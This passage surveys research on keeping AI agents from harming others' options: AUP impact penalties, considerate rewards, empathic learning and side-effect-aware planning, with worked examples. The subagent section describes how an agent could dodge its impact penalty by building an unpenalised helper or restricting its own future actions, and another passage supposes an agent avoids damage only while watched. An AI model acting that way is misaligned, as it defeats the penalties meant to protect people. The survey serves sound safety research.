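Turner argued in 2020 that AUP could prevent catastrophes without any information about people or their values. The argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so an advanced agent with the wrong goal has a reason to take power from people. A large enough penalty on each gain in power would remove this reason, and people would keep the abilities they had.

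The argument works well for things that only one party can have at a time, such as the master key. If the robot leaves it on the hook, other people can still use it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether AUP works in general. AUP limits how well the agent can pursue its own goals, but the aim is to preserve how well a person can pursue theirs. Limiting the agent protects people's ability to pursue their goals only if they can do roughly as much alongside a weak agent as they could without it. Shah doubted that this would hold unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

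An agent can also destroy what others need without gaining anything. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and carelessly lets one escape. The pandemic would not make the AI better at designing viruses, so a penalty only on gains in that ability would apply when the AI read a biology textbook but not when it caused the pandemic.

Earlier in the same discussion, Turner suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent might realise that breaking things would get it into trouble, and so avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. The agent would only get into trouble if people noticed the damage and traced it to the agent. Switching off an AI that caused a pandemic also wouldn't undo the pandemic.

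Random auxiliary goals cover part of this gap, because the penalty also counts losses in the robot's ability to achieve them. However, the penalty can be very small. Suppose a robot can reach and stay in any of 100 states, travel time doesn't matter, and each auxiliary goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1. On average, the best state for a goal is worth 100/101, or about 0.99. If the robot permanently puts half the states out of reach, the best remaining state is worth 50/51 on average, or about 0.98, so attainable value falls by only about 1%.

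Suppose the lost half contains every state in which a neighbour's reading glasses are intact. The robot, which doesn't need glasses, receives 1% of the penalty it would receive for being switched off, while the neighbour can't read. A larger λ would increase the penalty for breaking the glasses, but it would increase every other penalty by the same factor. To increase only the penalty for breaking the glasses, the designer would have to know that somebody needs them.

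### Building another agent to avoid the penalty

A penalty on the agent's own power also does not cover the power of any machine it builds. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed earlier impact penalties, illustrates this problem in *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful. In his example, a robot has to get a robot, itself or another, onto a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, which a robot can reach only by teleporting.

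The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. Moving closer would improve its chances of reaching the red button, and moving away would reduce them. With a high enough λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, and presses the blue button without becoming powerful.

If there are spare parts nearby, it has a better option:

1. It builds a second robot without moving closer to a teleporter. Its own quickest route to the red button stays the same, so it pays no penalty.
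2. It programs the second robot to press the blue button, with no penalty on the second robot's own power.
3. The second robot enters a teleporter and presses the button. The first robot does nothing from then on, so its action is identical to the "no action" in the formula, and its penalty is always zero.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong has the first robot give the second a conditional instruction. If the first robot pursues the red button, the second must keep the first robot's chances of success exactly as they were. Otherwise the second can do whatever it likes. The first robot never pursues the button, so the second is unconstrained, but the penalty is calculated from what would happen if the first did pursue it.

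More generally, AUP measures what an agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce the penalty by restricting its own future actions. Building a second robot is one convenient way to do this. A robot could also disable its ability to turn, then walk straight past a red button with a lower penalty because it could no longer turn towards the button.

One reply is that a powerful second robot would probably affect the first robot's chances of achieving at least some of its auxiliary goals. With many such goals, it would be hard to keep all of those chances constant. Armstrong accepts that this adds many constraints, but expects an intelligent agent to be good at satisfying them. The penalty also only has to be lower than the penalty for doing the job directly, not zero.

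Turner called the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement" and proposed using the agent's task as the only auxiliary goal, since an agent could hardly become much better at its task while its measured ability to do that task stayed the same. Armstrong found a way around this too. The robot could program its helper to hold the robot back for one turn if the helper was finished on time, and to start work at once if the helper was finished a turn late. Building the helper and pausing would then lead to the same result, so building it would not count as a gain.

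Krakovna objected that this version no longer prevents ordinary side effects, even in principle, because a broken vase has no effect on most tasks. Turner had tested it only in the off-switch level, where the agent disabled the switch when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the earlier learned version.

Nobody has shown an AUP agent using this trick, and the agents in the grid levels and SafeLife could not build another agent. Nayebi addresses the possibility by requiring any agent that the first one creates to accept shutdown too. This requirement concerns whether people can stop the second agent, not how much it can do before they try, which is Armstrong's objection.

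### Putting other people's goals into the penalty

An obvious fix is to replace the random auxiliary goals with the goals of the people nearby. The penalty then covers things they care about, such as the glasses. But Qᵢ is still the most that the *agent* could achieve for goal i, so the penalty preserves the agent's ability to achieve these people's goals rather than their own ability to achieve them.

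Suppose one auxiliary goal is a neighbour's wish for tea, and the robot moves the kettle to a shelf that only it can reach. Making tea now takes the robot slightly longer, so its attainable value for that goal falls from 9 to 8, while the neighbour's falls from 9 to 0. The penalty is based on the robot's drop of 1. That would accurately reflect the neighbour's loss if the robot always made tea on request, but the formula only considers whether the robot is able to make it.

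To protect the neighbour's own ability, the designer would have to calculate the value with the neighbour choosing the actions. That takes a model of what the neighbour can reach, lift and understand, as well as what the neighbour wants.

### Tea and coffee

Preserving the agent's ability to serve people is more useful when several principals share one agent and may later change its instructions. Turner worked out a version for this case in 2021. In his example, one principal wants coffee and the other wants tea. The agent starts out making one cup of each per turn. It can switch to making two cups of coffee or two cups of tea, but then it can never make the other drink again.

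The principals agree to weight coffee by θ and tea by 1 − θ. If θ is above one half, an agent that maximises the weighted total switches to coffee, and the tea drinker gets nothing from then on.

This can be bad for the coffee drinker too. Suppose the tea drinker might find a diamond, which is worthless to the tea drinker but worth 1,000 cups to the coffee drinker. The tea drinker would exchange it for control of the agent. But if the agent can no longer make tea, control of it is worth nothing to the tea drinker, so they won't make the exchange.

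Turner's reward adds a term for the value of keeping both options open:

R = θu_c + (1 − θ)u_m + [p/(1 − p)] · [θV_c + (1 − θ)V_m]

Here u_c and u_m are the cups of coffee and tea (matcha, in Turner's example) made this turn. V_c and V_m are the most the agent could achieve from its current state if it served only the coffee drinker or only the tea drinker. The principals change the agent's instructions with probability p on any turn. Dividing the delayed-specification formula by 1 − p gives the same expression, with θ as the probability that coffee is the true objective.

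The table uses θ = 0.6, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, so p/(1 − p) is 1/9.

| | Keep making both | Switch to coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cups this turn | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| V_c | 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 | 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 |
| V_m | 19 | 0 |
| Value of open options | 19 ÷ 9 = 2.11 | 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33 |
| Total per turn | 3.11 | 2.53 |

Without the added term, the agent switches to coffee, which scores 1.2 against 1 for making both. With the term, it keeps making both. This barely reduces the coffee drinker's future options, since V_c is 19 instead of 20, whereas switching would reduce V_m from 19 to 0.

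The protection has limits even in this small example. If the chance of new instructions is below about 2.8% per turn, the agent switches to coffee. It also switches at p = 0.1 if coffee's weight is above about 0.74. The added term therefore gives less protection to a principal with little bargaining power, who may need it most.

Unlike ordinary AUP, this reward is a bonus for ability, so it again gives the agent an incentive to gain power. An agent that took over a second kitchen would raise both V_c and V_m and receive a larger bonus, regardless of who had been using that kitchen.

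Turner listed three unsolved problems with the proposal. The first is that, when there are several agents, one that can make tea may still prevent another from making it. The second is how to specify each principal's objective. The third is how to keep the agent open to correction, since its ability to serve people doesn't help them if they can't get it to use that ability. Turner had spent less than 20 hours on the idea and had barely considered more than two principals. Turner was also unsure whether a formula for an agent uncertain about one true goal should apply to a compromise between two people who each know what they want.

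## Rewarding an agent for the value it leaves to others

Under AUP, a robot that put the kettle out of its neighbour's reach received almost no penalty, because the penalty measured only what the robot could still do. In 2022, Alamdari and colleagues proposed a considerate reward that uses the neighbour's value function instead. When the acting agent finishes its task, it receives an extra reward that depends on how well other people can expect to do from the state it leaves.

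### How the reward works

At every step before the last, the agent receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)

At the step that takes it into a terminal state, it receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(𝒱, P, s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the agent's own task. 𝒱 is a list of possible value functions, and P gives the probability of each. The function F combines the values these value functions assign to the final state s′ into one number. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' values count. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the agent has its ordinary reward and ignores everyone else. If α₁ is 0, its own task reward does not count. A negative α₂ would reward the agent for making other people worse off, a misuse that Alamdari and colleagues warn about.

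Three value functions on the list could belong to three flatmates, each equally likely to cook next, or to one flatmate who might want any of three meals. The formula treats both cases alike, so the designer doesn't have to say how many people there are or what actions they can take. A value function can also allow for changes that happen after the agent leaves and before the next person arrives, by averaging over the states the kitchen might be in when that person gets there.

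The future-task reward is a special case of this formula when γ is 1. It gives the agent a share 1 − γ of its bonus at each step before the agent finishes. When γ is 1, that share is zero, so the whole bonus comes at the end, as it does here. The two rewards are then identical if α₁ is 1, α₂ equals β, and the list contains only the acting agent's own attainable values for the future tasks, with the same probabilities.

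This overlap covers only a limited version of the future-task reward. A future task gives a reward of 1 on completion, so without discounting (γ = 1) the future-task reward depends on whether the agent can still complete the task, but not on how long it takes. The considerate reward can reflect delays even without discounting, because the other agents' value functions can include a penalty for every step.

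### Average, worst case or losses only

Alamdari and colleagues give three versions of F:

- **Expected value:** Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average value of the final state.
- **Worst case:** the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- **Losses only:** Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. A gain over the initial state earns nothing extra, while a loss lowers the reward.

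They compared these versions in a small grid with one doll and six agents, each with its own entrance. Every agent wanted to play with the doll and then leave by the entrance it had used, and each step cost 1. The acting agent went first, with α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 10. With the expected-value version, it left the doll close to most of the entrances. With the worst-case version, it left the doll where the furthest agent had the shortest possible walk. With the losses-only version, it returned the doll to its original position, because moving it anywhere else would have made agent 6 worse off. An agent that considered only its own future visits left the doll at its own entrance, and an agent with no auxiliary reward took the doll with it when it left.

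In a simpler, invented example, five people use a corridor, entering at squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the doll starts at square 7. Each person's value is the negative of the distance from their entry square to the doll. All five are equally likely to come next, and the robot loses no reward by carrying the doll.

| Version of F | Doll at square 2 | Doll at square 5 | Doll left at square 7 | Best place |
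|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −2.4 | −3.8 | −5 | 2 |
| Worst case | −8 | −5 | −7 | 5 |
| Losses only | −6 | −5.4 | −5 | 7 |

Moving the doll from square 7 to square 2 would save four people a total of 18 steps and add five steps for the person at square 10. The losses-only version doesn't count the 18 steps saved, so the robot leaves the doll where it is. The worst-case version doesn't account for how likely each person is to come, so the robot would still choose square 5 even if the person at square 10 came once a year.

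The losses-only version compares values one function at a time, so a gain for one person can cancel a loss for another only if they share a value function. If the designer uses a single function for a whole household, the robot could break one flatmate's mug, save another some work, and lose no reward. Even with one function per person, the best policy may cause a harm and do just enough good to balance it, as Alamdari and colleagues note in their 2021 version.

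### Four kitchens

The kitchen experiments compared the expected-value version of the considerate reward with the ordinary task reward and with a reward similar to the future-task reward. Under this last reward, the agent valued the next cook's task as if it were going to do that task itself. It knew what the next cook wanted to make, and its only mistake was to assume that the next cook had the same abilities as the agent. Both caring coefficients were 1, and each action reduced the reward by 1.

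Each cell in the table gives the acting agent's extra steps, then the next cook's. Both are relative to the number of steps each would have needed if it had started from the initial state and ignored everyone else.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Own future value | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
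| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, where the extra step is closing the fridge, both auxiliary rewards work equally well because the two cooks have the same abilities.

In Peanut, only the next cook has an allergy, so the agent that considers its own future values a clean kitchen and a disinfected one equally. Disinfecting takes an extra step, which would lower this agent's total reward by 1 with no benefit to it. The allergic cook's value function is far lower for a kitchen that is clean but not disinfected, so only the considerate agent has a reason to disinfect.

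In Salt, the next cook can't finish unless the acting agent puts the salt back. The table shows that this takes the acting agent one extra step, whether it uses the high shelf or a lower one. A tall agent that considers only itself therefore has little reason to choose the shelf that suits a shorter cook, while the considerate agent chooses that shelf without needing more steps than the high shelf would take.

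In the Cookies example, the reward also encourages the agent to help. The next cook needs a hot oven, and preheating takes two steps, turning the oven on and waiting. The acting agent has no use for the oven, but it spends one step turning it on, which saves the next cook both steps. By the same calculation, it would not do this if α₂ were below one half. It also would not do this under the losses-only version, which gives no reward for improving on the initial state. Designers who want the agent to leave things alone may prefer that version, since people may not want an oven turned on in an empty kitchen without being asked.

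### When more caring lowers the total

Alamdari and colleagues studied the caring coefficient in Craft-World, a grid modelled on Minecraft. An agent has to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there, and leave. It can take the key with it or leave it in one of two storage places. It can also carry an extra hammer and extra wood to the factory for the next agent. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and leaving extra wood adds a further penalty of 12. The researchers kept α₁ at 1 and trained the agent at 700 settings of α₂ from 0 to 7.

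At α₂ = 0, the agent left with the key, and the next agent couldn't make a box. When α₂ was just above 0, the agent returned the key before leaving, which helped the next agent a lot while the first agent lost little or no reward. As α₂ rose further, the agent put the key near the door where the next agent would come in and carried the extra materials to the factory. This saved the next agent a few steps, but the first agent lost more than that, so the average reward of the two fell.

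This fall follows from the formula. Without discounting, an agent with both coefficients at 1 maximises its own total reward plus the next agent's, so no other setting can give a higher sum. At α₂ = 7, the agent will give up almost 7 of its own reward to raise the next agent's by 1. Suppose that leaving extra wood lowers the first agent's reward by 12 and raises the next agent's by 4, by saving it 4 steps. The first agent will leave the wood whenever α₂ is above 3, and each time their combined reward falls by 8.

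The lower average is a loss only if a step matters as much to the first agent as to the second. A household robot's time may be worth much less than a person's, and its owner could reasonably want it to take five extra steps to save someone one step. In that case α₂ sets how much the person's effort counts relative to the robot's. Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version with a separate coefficient for each person.

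### Keeping other people's skills usable

A designer may know what people need to be able to do without knowing how much they value it. For this case Alamdari and colleagues replace value functions with *options*. An option is a skill or routine that someone can carry out, together with the set of states in which they can start it. When the acting agent finishes, it receives

γ · α₂ · (the probability that the next person can start the option they want)

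If all the options are equally likely, this reward is proportional to the number of options that people can still start. If the list contains only options that were available at the beginning, the reward encourages the agent to preserve existing abilities.

The mail-room experiment, in which the agent must choose where to leave the only key, used this version. Each of the five other users was equally likely to come next. The table shows where the agent left the key when α₁ was 1.

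| α₂ | Where the agent left the key | Users who could fetch a package |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1, the nearest place | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common area, the furthest place | 100% |

With equal coefficients, the agent left the key where three of the five users could not reach it, to avoid a slightly longer walk. Each user who can reach the key adds α₂/5 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. At α₂ = 1, moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 would help two more users but add only 0.4, less than the 1 lost for a single step. At α₂ = 5, the same move adds 2. The last user can enter only the common area, so leaving the key there adds another 1 at α₂ = 5 and 5 at α₂ = 25.

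The coefficient is therefore the maximum number of steps the agent will take to make everyone's option available. Equal coefficients here treat a person's whole ability to collect a package as worth only one step of walking. Another version multiplies each option by a value function, so that being unable to fetch medicine can count for more than being unable to fetch a catalogue. The designer then needs information about people's values, which the simpler version doesn't require.

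### The incentive never to finish

The considerate reward includes the future value for other people only when the agent reaches a terminal state. If that value is negative, the agent can avoid the loss by never finishing. The value can be negative through no fault of the agent. In the kitchen experiments, every step gives a reward of −1, so the next cook's value is negative simply because making dinner takes time.

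Suppose that γ is 0.9, α₁ is 1, α₂ is 5 and each step gives a reward of −1. The robot is one step from finishing, and the next cook will need five steps whatever the robot does. The cook's value is then about −4.1. If the robot finishes, it receives −1 for the step and about −18 for the cook's value, or about −19 in total. If it waits in the kitchen forever, its discounted rewards add up to −10, so it waits and the cook never gets in.

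Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under certain conditions. Their Proposition 1 applies to the expected-value version when there is no discounting, every step of the agent's own task has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. Every optimal policy then finishes with probability 1. The proof compares the two possibilities:

1. If a policy has some chance of never finishing, the agent may pay step costs forever. Without discounting, these costs have no limit, so the policy's expected total is minus infinity.
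2. A policy that is certain to finish has a finite total, even after the agent has paid for the others' low values.
3. The policy that might never finish is therefore worse, and cannot be optimal.

α₁ must also be above zero for the argument to hold. An agent with α₁ = 0 receives no penalty for its own steps, so it could wait forever.

These conditions held in the kitchen, where γ was 1 and every action cost 1. They fail for any agent that discounts the future or earns rewards while it works, such as a cleaning robot rewarded for each room. The losses-only version doesn't remove the problem, since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) is still negative if V(s₀) was negative for the next cook. One remedy is to subtract V(s₀), so that an agent that leaves everyone as well off as before receives zero at the end. That agent would gain nothing by waiting, but an agent that had already done damage still would gain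 by it.

The future-task reward avoids this incentive by paying part of its bonus at every step.

### When others act at the same time

In the 2021 version of their paper, Alamdari and colleagues also let two agents work in Craft-World together. They used the version of the reward that counts the other agent's expected reward at every step, here with weight α₂. They removed the choice to carry extra materials because the number of states grows quickly with two agents moving on the grid.

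Both agents had to make a box and leave, and they had only one key between them. The second agent followed a fixed script. If the key was available, it collected the key, then the hammer and the wood, made its box, and returned the key to a storage place near the exit. Otherwise, it waited there for the key. If the key never came back, it received −100 for failing to make a box.

| α₂ | Acting agent | Second agent | Total | What the acting agent did |
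|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | left with the key |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | used the key first, then returned it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | let the second agent use the key first |

The thresholds follow from the rewards in the table. Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Going second lowers the acting agent's reward by 8 and raises the other agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1. Going second leaves the total reward at −58 and changes only which agent waits.

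The first threshold is tiny because the researchers set the second agent's reward for failure at −100, so a slight concern for others would not always be enough. If that reward had been −12, returning the key would have gained the second agent only 2, and the acting agent would have kept the key until α₂ reached one half.

The generous policy in the last row also relies on the second agent's script. An agent that lets the other agent take the only key can finish its own box only if the other agent brings the key back, which the scripted agent always did. Real people and other learning agents may change their behaviour once they notice that the robot gives way.

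Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that respond to each other in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gave a fixed weight λ to the other player's payoff and 1 − λ to its own.

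In a single round with these payoffs, an agent with λ above 0.4 scores higher by its own measure if it cooperates, whatever the other player does. Even against an opponent that is certain to defect, cooperating scores 5λ and defecting scores 1. Two such agents will keep cooperating, but a selfish opponent can take 5 every round while the caring agent gets 0. In the simulations too, cooperation lasted when both agents gave the other's payoff a large weight, and an agent that did so alone was systematically exploited. Agents that learned to predict their opponent but gave no weight to its payoff did not start cooperating.

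A household robot needs to protect its own payoff less than a player in this game does. But its effort is limited, and with a fixed coefficient, one flatmate who always leaves a mess could take up time the robot would otherwise spend on everyone else.

### What the experiments assume

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues ran all their experiments in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* in small grids with deterministic actions. The other agents had learned policies, except for the scripted agent in the simultaneous case and the mail-room users, whom the researchers described only by the places where they could get the key. The researchers trained the learned policies first, derived the other agents' value functions from them, and then gave these functions to the acting agent. The acting agent usually knew exactly which value function applied, but in the doll experiment it had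 to allow for six possible ones.

The other agents also learned their policies by maximising their own reward, so they acted nearly as well as they could. The experiments therefore don't test the case of a person who could make dinner but doesn't look in the cupboard where the robot has put the eggs.

The results show that an agent with correct information about others' values will act on it, and that the coefficients change its behaviour as expected. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to obtain a realistic set of value functions. They suggested that designers could get one by watching people in the environment, running simulations or asking many people. They warned that a wrong set could make the agent cause harm while trying to help.

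### Estimating others' values by swapping places

An earlier method avoids the need for this information by having the agent imagine itself in the other's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based it on the golden rule of treating others as one would like them to treat oneself. Their agent learns two sets of Q-values with neural networks. One estimates its own future reward in the usual way. The other, which it uses to choose actions, estimates

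w · (its own value) + (1 − w) · (its own value if the two had swapped places)

The weight w sets how selfish the agent is. At w = 1 it is an ordinary learner, and near 0 it acts almost entirely for the other agent.

In one test, a robot shared a small room with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, their positions determined which one was injured. An injured robot stopped working, and an injured cat left the room. The robot received a reward of 1 for every step it kept working, up to 500 steps. Selfish robots injured the cat more often, which made survival easier because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat. They could value the cat's safety because the cat had injured them in the same way, and they projected that experience onto it. A robot that could not be injured would lack that experience.

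In the other test, a robot and a person collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, the next 0.9, and so on. The robot hoarded batteries at w = 1 and took fewer than the person did at w = 0.25. The split was most equal at w = 0.5.

The method assumes the other agent wants what the robot wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall socket, while a cat would not. The method would also fail in the Peanut kitchen, because a robot that imagined itself in the next cook's place would still have no allergy. The researchers had to program the swap by hand, and the robot could imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

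*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) kept the swap but dropped the assumption of a shared task. The agent learns attainable values for random goals, as in AUP, then calculates how each of its actions would change those values from the other agent's position. The auxiliary reward is the average change. Because the goals are random, this reward measures something close to the other agent's general ability rather than its welfare. The method still assumes that the other agent could do whatever the first agent could do from the same place.

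They tested this with a person trapped in a large vat that the agent could smash. The agent could also fall into a vat and get stuck, so it had learned how little it could do from there. A second auxiliary term, similar to a losses-only AUP penalty, discouraged damage to the surroundings. In four layouts with a trapped person, agents with both terms rescued the person in at least 99.5% of the final training episodes. Agents with only the damage penalty did so in at most 0.3%, because smashing a vat counted as damage and nothing rewarded them for freeing anyone. Bussmann's method rescued people close to the robot's shortest path but did poorly when a rescue required a detour.

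The term for other people wasn't enough by itself either. In an empty room with one vat, agents without the damage penalty smashed the vat almost every time to take a shorter path. The method counts only people who are present, whereas a considerate reward can also include someone who will need the vat tomorrow.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) extended the idea to groups in which every agent is learning. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same prediction to what it observes happening to the others, without seeing their rewards. In a game with five agents, a door opened only if at least three of them pulled a lever. Each agent that pulled lost 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door when it opened gained 10. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever. The best agents that used predicted rewards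 reached the maximum group total of 17, as did agents that saw the others' true rewards.

A second game shows the difference between considering other agents' reward so far and considering their value, which includes the reward they can expect later. Agents ate apples that grew only if someone cleaned a river, and cleaning earned no reward. Some agents received a penalty for being better off than the others. If they compared only recent true rewards, an agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of one that had just cleaned, even though apples were about to grow for the cleaner. With a strong penalty, these agents stopped eating altogether. Agents that used predicted rewards and added an estimate of each agent's future value kept eating, and each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

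That estimate worked only when the agents could see the whole map. When each agent saw only the area around itself, the estimates of future value became misleading and cooperation collapsed. Cooperation partly recovered when the researchers removed the estimates.

Mohamed and colleagues also made apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the rest. An agent that judged the others by its own rewards could not detect this difference. Agents using predicted rewards still shared more evenly than agents given the true rewards, and the group totals were similar. But under both methods, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others.

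## Planning so that other agents' goals stay reachable

A considerate reward needs a number for how much each final state is worth to the next person. Klassen and colleagues' *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* requires less information. The acting agent has a list of goals that others might pursue, such as making an omelette, and it looks for a plan that leaves as many of them as possible within reach. The method uses symbolic planning, in which a designer writes down what every action does and a search program finds a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. The agent receives no rewards and does not learn by trial and error.

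### Three kinds of side effect

In symbolic planning, a state is a list of the facts that are true, and any fact not on the list is false. Each action is defined by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. For example, taking a pan off its hook requires the pan to be on the hook, makes "the cook has the pan" true and makes "the pan is on the hook" false. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end, and a plan can freely change any fact outside that set.

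Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect:

- A *changed-fact side effect* is a fact that differs from the initial state although the goal did not ask for the change.
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached a goal from the initial state, but after the plan no sequence of its own actions reaches it.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached a goal by following its usual policy, but after the plan that policy no longer works.

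A goal side effect resembles a loss of attainable value, V∗, and a policy side effect resembles a loss of V^π, the value of following a particular policy π. If a goal becomes unreachable, every policy for reaching it fails, but one policy can fail while another still reaches the goal.

To compare plans, the designer lists pairs of a goal g and an agent i that might pursue it, and gives each pair a weight w. The planner minimises

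score = Σ w(g, i) · [1 if agent i can no longer reach g, otherwise 0]

The score for policies is the same sum, taken over pairs of a goal and a policy. Both scores count only losses, so helping one person never makes up for blocking another. They also ignore delays, so an omelette counts as equally reachable whether it takes two steps or forty.

### A truck, a beaver and a raccoon

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a robot truck that has to drive to a factory. The truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares.

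If it drives straight to the factory and cleans nothing, it blocks all three goals. Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* compares several ways of using the three cleanings. The table shows two of them, with every weight set to 1.

| Truck's plan | Beaver to tree | Beaver to wood | Raccoon to fountain | Goals lost | Usual plans broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
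| Clean nothing | blocked | blocked | blocked | 3 | 3 |
| Clean for the beaver only | usual path | usual path | blocked | 1 | 1 |
| Clean for both animals | usual path | blocked | new path | 1 | 2 |

Keeping all three goals reachable would take four cleanings. With only three cleanings, both plans get the same goal score. The policy score favours the plan that cleans only for the beaver, because the other plan leaves oil on the raccoon's usual path, so the raccoon has to find a different one.

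Klassen and McIlraith give two reasons to care about this. Finding a new plan takes effort, and the other agent may not know that its old plan has stopped working. A nurse who reaches into the usual drawer for a drug may lose time in an emergency, even if a robot has only moved the drug to the next cupboard. But protecting habits can conflict with protecting goals more evenly, as it does here, where the plan that leaves the raccoon with nothing gets the better policy score.

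The 2022 definition of a policy is less strict than the one in the preliminary report, which required the other agent's exact plan to still work from its first action. Suppose a cook plans to fill a pan and then boil pasta, but the robot has already filled the pan. The cook can't fill a full pan, so under the earlier definition the plan fails and the robot's help counts as damage. Under the 2022 definition, the cook starts from the last step that still leads to the goal, which here is boiling the pasta.

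### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues rewrite, or *compile*, the side-effect problem as one of finding the plan with the lowest total action cost, which ordinary planners can already do. They build on *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009), which shows how to replace optional goals with action costs.

For policies, the compiled problem works like this:

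1. The acting agent uses its normal actions, all of which are free, until it achieves its own goal. A special action then ends its turn.
2. For each listed policy, the planner must add one of two bookkeeping actions. The first is free, but is available only if the policy still works. The second is always available and costs w.
3. The plan is complete only when the planner has dealt with every policy on the list.

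The planner minimizes the weighted number of broken policies. To check whether a policy still works, the compilation goes backwards through the other agent's plan and calculates which facts each remaining part needs. To find changed facts, the bookkeeping actions compare each fact with its initial value.

Goals are harder, because the planner has to find out whether any plan would reach them. When the truck arrives at the factory, the compiled problem saves a copy of the state. The planner then tries to move the beaver to the tree, and restores the saved state before trying the wood and again before trying the raccoon. This assumes that others are as good at planning as the search program. For example, the fountain counts as reachable even if no raccoon would find the only route to it.

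Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, prove that an optimal plan for each compiled problem gives the acting agent a plan with the lowest possible score. Any remaining side effects are unavoidable given the task, the actions and the list.

The compilation doesn't penalize the acting agent's normal actions, so the truck would drive a hundred extra squares to keep one goal of tiny weight reachable. Klassen and colleagues list the trade-off between plan cost and side effects as future work.

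### Results on ten problems

The experiments used the truck problem and nine problems adapted from planning competitions, in which the agents were aircraft carrying passengers, robots painting floor tiles that nobody could stand on afterwards, or hoists moving crates. All weights were 1. The table shows totals across the ten problems, which together listed 52 policies and 27 goals.

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Policies broken | Goals lost | Planning time per problem |
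|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 s |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6–20 s |
| Broken policies | not reported | 11 | not reported | 5–10 s |
| Lost goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 14–97 s |

Minimising the number of changed facts protected other agents' goals poorly. In the truck problem, it reduced the count from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three animal goals. Every oily square counts equally, so the planner does not prioritise cleaning the squares that the animals need. In one tile-painting problem, the planner changed two facts instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

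The evidence is broader for protecting policies than for protecting goals. Ordinary planning broke at least two listed policies in all ten problems but blocked goals in only three. Klassen and colleagues chose problems in which agents could get in each other's way, and wrote the lists of goals by hand. The totals therefore show that the method can find less harmful plans, but they don't measure how much harm it would prevent in an ordinary building.

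Computing time is a more serious obstacle. The times above leave out compilation, which took up to 18 seconds. The researchers also repeated one crate problem with three times as many objects, all the added ones irrelevant. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but planning to protect policies went from 6 seconds to 159, and compiling went from 1 second to 50. Planning to protect goals rose less, from 16 seconds to 54, but it used a different planner (LAMA instead of LM-Cut), so the two increases are hard to compare. A real kitchen contains hundreds of irrelevant objects. Klassen and colleagues attribute much of the compilation time to their program, which writes out every action for every combination of objects, and they suggest ways to avoid this.

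### Why protect a goal that nobody is likely to pursue?

The best plan also depends on what the weights mean. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent will act next and pursue a particular goal, the score is the probability that the next agent's goal is blocked. Designers could estimate these probabilities from experience. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a library, where visitors are likely to want to borrow a book.

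Suppose the next trip will be to the tree with probability 60%, to the fountain with probability 35% and to the wood with probability 5%. If the truck cleans for both animals, there is a 5% chance that the next trip's goal will be blocked. If it cleans only for the beaver, the chance is 35%. The planner therefore gives up access to the wood.

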